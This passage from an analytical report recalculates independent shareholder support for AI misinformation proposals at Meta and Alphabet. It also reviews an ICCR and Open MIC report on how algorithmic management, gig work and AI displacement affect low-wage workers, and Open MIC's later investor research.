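Microsoft's 21.2% needs no adjustment, because each of its voting shares carries one vote. At Meta and Alphabet, Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares, which insiders mostly hold, carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg alone had 61% of Meta's votes in 2024, as Arjuna's Julia Cedarholm told ESG Investor.

Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) records 838,763,123 votes for the misinformation proposal and 4,175,425,461 against, which is 16.7% in favour. It reports 3,448,102,660 Class B "shares" at the meeting. This figure must count votes rather than shares, because adding it to the number of Class A shares present gives almost exactly the total number of votes at the meeting. If every Class B vote went against the proposal, other shareholders cast 727,322,801 of the opposing votes. Support among these independent shareholders was then 838,763,123 out of 1,566,085,924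 votes, or 53.6%.

The table applies the same method to Alphabet. Vote counts, in millions, come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The 2024 result is approximate because it uses the Class B total from 2026.

| | Meta 2024 | Alphabet 2024 | Alphabet 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 838.8 | 2,222.5 | 1,146 |
| Against | 4,175.4 | 10,395.8 | 11,180 |
| Raw support | 16.7% | 17.6% | 9.3% |
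| Class B votes removed | 3,448.1 | 8,357.8 | 8,357.8 |
| Against, without Class B | 727.3 | 2,038.0 | 2,822 |
| Independent vote | 53.6% | about 52% | 28.9% |
| Open MIC's figure | 53.6% and 56.3% | 45.7% | 28.9% |

The method assumes that holders of Class B shares cast all their votes against the proposal every time. It ignores abstentions and does not exclude any Class A shares that insiders own. If some Class B holders voted yes, independent support was lower than calculated. At Meta, there would have been no independent majority if just 1.6% of Class B votes had been in favour.

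Open MIC published two figures for Meta, 53.6% in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* and 56.3% in a later release on both companies. The first is correct, and the second most likely swapped two digits by mistake. The later release also reports 84% independent support at Meta for equal voting rights, which matches the result of the method above, so Open MIC doesn't seem to have changed its approach.

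### Why support fell at Alphabet

Open MIC's figures show independent support at Alphabet falling from 45.7% in 2024 to 28.9% in 2026, but they are not comparable because Open MIC excluded different sets of votes. To get 45.7%, it must have excluded about 7.75 billion opposing votes, about 600 million fewer than for 2026. According to its 2024 release, it excluded the founders and a small group of insiders, so it probably counted the votes of other Class B holders. Using the 2026 method for both years, support fell more steeply, from about 52% to 28.9%.

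Much of this was part of a wider decline. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The averages are a rough guide because the mix of proposals changed from year to year, but the misinformation proposal lost a smaller share of its support than the average did. At Alphabet, a proposal for equal voting rights won about 31% in both 2024 and 2026, so shareholders there hadn't turned against proposals in general.

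Vancity may also have lost votes because of its new wording. On the same ballot, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a report on the risks of misusing outside data to train AI. Its proposal followed the 2024 misinformation proposal almost phrase by phrase and won an estimated 37.6% of the independent vote, counting abstentions, compared with 28.6% for Vancity's. The two proposals covered different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that many investors were still willing to ask Alphabet for a report on an AI risk. Glass Lewis also found little support for proposals that told boards how to govern AI.

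Other circumstances had changed too. In 2024 the filers could point to that year's elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia. By 2026 Alphabet was publishing more about its AI, which may have satisfied some investors. Anima, an asset manager, was not satisfied and declared its support in advance. It explained in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* that an independent assessment could show where Alphabet's current measures fell short.

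The campaign may have reached fewer investors. Several groups filed in 2024, and Open MIC sent the SEC an exempt solicitation. PRI's database includes a similar letter for 2026, but by then SEC staff were objecting to small shareholders filing such letters on EDGAR. The vote totals can't show how much any of these changes mattered.

Alphabet could keep a similar proposal off its ballot for about three years because the 2026 proposal won 9.3% of the overall vote. Shareholders have now voted on the subject twice in five years, and in that case the current Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a similar proposal if the latest one won less than 15%.

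## Research for investors: the joint report on low-wage workers

On 1 October 2024, ICCR and Open MIC released *Dehumanization, Discrimination and Deskilling*, a report on how workplace technology affects people in badly paid jobs. Unlike a shareholder proposal, which makes one request of one company, the report offers investors evidence and questions that they can take to any employer whose shares they own. ICCR contributed through Advancing Worker Justice, a programme that brings shareholders together with worker organisations, and Open MIC contributed its knowledge of the technology. According to ICCR's *New Investor Brief Highlights Digital Tech’s Adverse Impact on Low-Wage Workers* (2024), the report draws on interviews with 19 labour and technology organisations and a review of existing research.

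ICCR cites an estimate from the charity Oxfam that more than 39 million US workers, nearly one in four, earn less than $17 an hour.

### How technology affects low-wage work

As AI takes over more of the tasks in an occupation, employers need fewer people in it. ICCR's *Artificial Intelligence and Job Displacement* cites forecasts by the consulting firm McKinsey that US office support could lose about 3.7 million jobs by 2030 and customer service about 2 million. Women hold many of these jobs.

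Algorithmic management means using software to schedule, monitor or discipline workers. In Amazon's warehouses, workers log items with scanners, which also show when the workers stop. The system counts these pauses, including bathroom breaks, as "time off task". According to ICCR's *Algorithmic Management Systems*, Amazon's guidelines reportedly told managers to identify the "top offender" on every shift.

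Gig companies such as Uber and Lyft can avoid paying for the time drivers spend waiting. A California ballot measure, Proposition 22, guarantees drivers at least 120% of the minimum wage, but only while a passenger is in the car. ICCR's *The Gig Economy and Low-Wage Workers* cites a 2024 analysis that put the median California driver's pay at $5.97 an hour before tips, after counting all working time and vehicle costs. The state minimum wage was $16 at the time.

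Data workers label the material used to train AI or screen violent posts for social media companies. Many work on platforms where clients pay for each completed task and the platform takes a fee. Nobody pays them to look for tasks or take qualification tests. ICCR's *The Exploitation of Data Workers* cites a finding by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that they did 20 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour. At that rate, a worker paid $4 for an hour of tasks earns $3 per hour worked.

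Automated hiring tools affect low-wage applicants mostly by rejecting them. The research group Upturn applied for entry-level jobs at 15 large employers around Washington, D.C., and found that the employers rarely used the tools to choose whom to hire but often used them to reject applicants automatically. ICCR's *Automated Hiring Tools* also describes a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, alleged that the company's software screened out women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company paid $365,000 to settle.

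The last subject is direct care, the work of home health aides, personal care aides and nursing assistants. A 2016 federal law requires electronic proof of personal care visits to patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Aides or their clients usually provide it through a phone app. The government wanted to prevent fraud, but critics say the app keeps aides and clients under constant surveillance. ICCR's *Case Study* suggests that investors take this up with lawmakers, since employers can't opt out.

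### What the interviews contributed

ICCR and Open MIC took all of these figures from consultants, academics, campaign groups and international bodies rather than from the interviews, and did no survey of their own. The interviews mainly provided expert judgement, for example that these were "early days" and that companies needed to disclose much more about the technology they use.

The most prominent figure from outside research is McKinsey's estimate that workers in the lowest-paid jobs are up to 14 times more likely than those in the highest-paid to need a new occupation. ICCR used it in its press release, and Open MIC repeated it in *Investor Brief on the Impact of Digital Tech on Low-Wage Workers*. The figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many people will have to change occupations, and changing occupations doesn't mean becoming unemployed. Despite its headline, Axios' *Low-wage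 earners are 14 times more likely to lose jobs to AI* (2023) explains that McKinsey thought these workers would probably find better-paid jobs in other industries. ICCR and Open MIC mention the need for retraining but not the prospect of better pay.

ICCR thanks the people and groups that advised on the report or reviewed parts of it. They include the AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation), the Communications Workers of America, and Turkopticon, which campaigns for workers on Amazon's task platform. ICCR also thanks academics and policy researchers, but no employer of low-wage workers. The groups closest to business were BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

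The report therefore presents companies' views mostly second-hand, including their claim that automated hiring is faster and finds more qualified people. It is good evidence that these harms occur, but weaker evidence of how common they are or whether the tools have benefits that offset them. For instance, a warehouse operator could have said how often its monitoring leads to a dismissal, although it might have refused.

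### Questions for a company that suspends workers by algorithm

ICCR's *Opportunities for Shareholder Engagement* turns the findings into questions for companies. The governance questions are about whether the board oversees workplace technology and has the expertise to do so. Others cover risk assessment, consultation with workers and unions, disclosure, and remedies for people who have been harmed.

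Suppose a delivery company's software suspends couriers when its app shows them as inactive for too long. An investor could adapt three of the questions:

- *Did the company assess the risks to workers before it introduced the software, and does it still do so?* It should have looked for innocent causes of inactivity, such as a frozen app. This is a foreseeable problem, since 62% of gig workers in one survey had lost pay because of technical trouble clocking in or out.
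- *Can workers see, correct and download their data?* Without the app's records, a courier would struggle to prove that it had frozen.
- *Can a suspended worker appeal to a human in every case?* The company could truthfully answer yes even if its reviewers approved every suspension within seconds.

None of the report's questions requires figures, so a company can easily answer them with a policy document. An investor would learn more by also asking how many suspensions the company overturns, how long appeals take and whether it pays couriers while they appeal.

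### Does treating workers better pay?

When the report came out, Connor said research showed that a company's profits and stock performance were "directly related" to how well it managed its workforce. ICCR's *Digital Tech and Workers* supports this with joint research by the asset manager Schroders and the California pension fund CalPERS, and with the views of a coalition of 36 institutional investors. The report presents this as evidence that good management and good returns go together, which could be partly because profitable companies can afford to treat their workers better.

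The evidence on surveillance is more persuasive. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined the results of 70 studies and found that electronic monitoring made employees more stressed and less satisfied, probably without improving their performance. Other researchers found that people managed by algorithms gave colleagues about 20% less advice, and worse advice, than people with human managers. A company may therefore lose little by dropping intrusive monitoring.

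Shareholders might not gain if gig companies paid for waiting time or recognised unions, since both could cost a lot. Nadira Narine, who directs Advancing Worker Justice, conceded that companies may see higher productivity and profits from the technology in the short term. The financial case is therefore more likely to convince a pension fund, which may own the shares for decades, than an investor who plans to sell next year.

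### Federal guidance and bills

The report asked investors to promote three pieces of federal guidance, but the change of administration soon undermined this advice. One piece was the Labor Department's principles on AI and worker well-being, written under an executive order by President Biden. President Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind policies made under that order if they hindered AI innovation, according to Davis Polk's *The AI regulatory and enforcement landscape* (2026). This left the principles with little official support.

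The other two documents came from the EEOC and explained how civil rights and disability law apply to hiring software. They date from 2022 and 2023, before Biden's order. An archived page from the EEOC (2025) shows that both were still listed in January 2025, but the agency removed them from its website that month. The laws themselves still apply, so employers can be liable for a discriminatory algorithm.

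ICCR and Open MIC also recommended three bills introduced in Congress in 2023. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would have restricted workplace surveillance, and the No Robot Bosses Act would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to hire or fire. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess the impact of automated decisions. All three lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by June 2026, according to Legal 500 (2026).

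States have been more active. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) reports that companies face a growing number of obligations when they use AI in employment. But such laws may change little in practice. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools, yet researchers at Cornell University found audits from only 18 of nearly 400 employers.

### The displacement forecasts in 2026

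McKinsey's forecasts run to 2030, so it is too early to judge them. But newer research complicates the idea that AI mainly threatens the lowest-paid workers. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), whose findings Innovative Human Capital summarises, found that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI were better paid and better educated than those in unexposed jobs. People with graduate degrees made up 17% of the most exposed group and about 4.5% of the unexposed group.

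However, the European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, warns that exposure studies often overestimate job losses because they consider what AI could do, not whether using it would be economical or politically acceptable. The agency also says most experts expect AI to assist highly paid workers, while people in routine jobs lose work or become less secure. Low-paid workers could therefore be less exposed on average but worse off when AI does affect their jobs. Equitable Growth (2026) finds "little agreement among experts" about the overall effect.

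The joint report's chapter on displacement acknowledged that generative AI might affect higher-paid workers most, but neither organisation mentioned this when announcing the report.

Later evidence fits the report's account of surveillance and gig work more closely. In consultations for *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study by Germany's development agency, GIZ, participants described employers checking on data workers by live video and tolerating few mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *The Platform Economy Runs on Inequality* (2025) describes a driver who earned $20 in some hours and $2 in others. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such treatment is.

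### Company talks and new proposals

ICCR says its members have since raised all six of the report's subjects with companies. ICCR also researched 12 companies for possible talks about the rights of content moderators. It presents this research, its consultation of 19 organisations and a new website as signs of impact, but these are its own activities and don't show whether anything changed for workers.

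ICCR also runs the Global Platform Workers Solidarity Project with Equidem, a labour rights group. According to ICCR's *The Human Cost Of Efficiency*, the project brought together more than 100 people, including platform-worker organisers and union representatives. ICCR has also called for a binding ILO treaty to protect gig workers. Equidem published its own report on data workers in May 2025 and shared the findings with Meta and OpenAI (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

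The joint report did not set off a wave of shareholder proposals. Proposals on human capital, which covers how companies treat their workers, fell from 137 in 2024 to 93 in 2025, according to Weekly Voice's *2026 Proxy Season Preview* (2026). One explanation is that investors increasingly prefer to discuss these subjects with companies privately.

Some proposals in 2026 concerned technology at work. The American Bazaar reports that Walmart investors asked for more information on how the company applies its AI principles, and pointed to an algorithm that had replaced seniority as the basis for hourly workers' annual raises. Equifax agreed to disclose more about the risks and human impacts of its AI, and the filers withdrew their proposal. That agreement is less directly about workers, although employers are among the customers for Equifax's data. It is unclear whether either proposal drew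 on the joint report.

### Open MIC's later research

Open MIC's next publications focused more on the AI industry itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay written while she was deputy director, Mocle (2025) argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals human thinking, was largely a sales pitch. She doubted that generative AI would become profitable, and warned that trouble at one AI company could spread to others because they were investing in one another and buying one another's services. She urged investors to ask what companies' valuations were based on, who oversaw the technology, how companies vetted military and other sensitive uses, and how they counted carbon emissions.

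Mocle wrote that AI scaling had plateaued, but models have since become far more capable. The questions about spending and oversight are still useful, because a powerful product can be unprofitable or badly governed.

In autumn 2025 Open MIC began testing Material Tech, a newsletter and website for investors who struggle to keep up with technology news. According to Open MIC's *Material Tech newsletter*, each article should show how the news affects companies in an investor's portfolio. The early articles on workers focused more on office jobs than the joint report had. One article (Open MIC, 2025) attributed rising unemployment among graduates to several causes, including companies hiring fewer beginners because they expected to automate the work later.

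Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) on AI law summarises research by Jola Ilori, a student attorney at a Georgetown Law clinic. The brief predicts that states will continue to lead on regulation and that any federal law will probably set a minimum standard without overriding state laws. It also warns of employment lawsuits and suits by investors who say a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

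A month earlier, Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) on share structures had criticised the planned stock market listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk would hold shares with ten votes each, so nobody could remove him as chief executive without his consent. Open MIC wanted investors to demand better terms before OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signalled that they might go public, set theirs. The SpaceX listing still raised more than $75 billion, and the company ended its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

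Open MIC also blamed multi-class shares for "persistent financial underperformance", but the evidence is mixed. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) cites a 2024 study of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US stock index, which found that those with multi-class shares did better on average over five and ten years. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* covers large new listings between 2011 and 2021, which are a closer comparison for SpaceX. Shares in 79% of the multi-class companies fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, compared with 50% of the others. Open MIC's argument about accountability is stronger, because it holds whether or not the shares do well.
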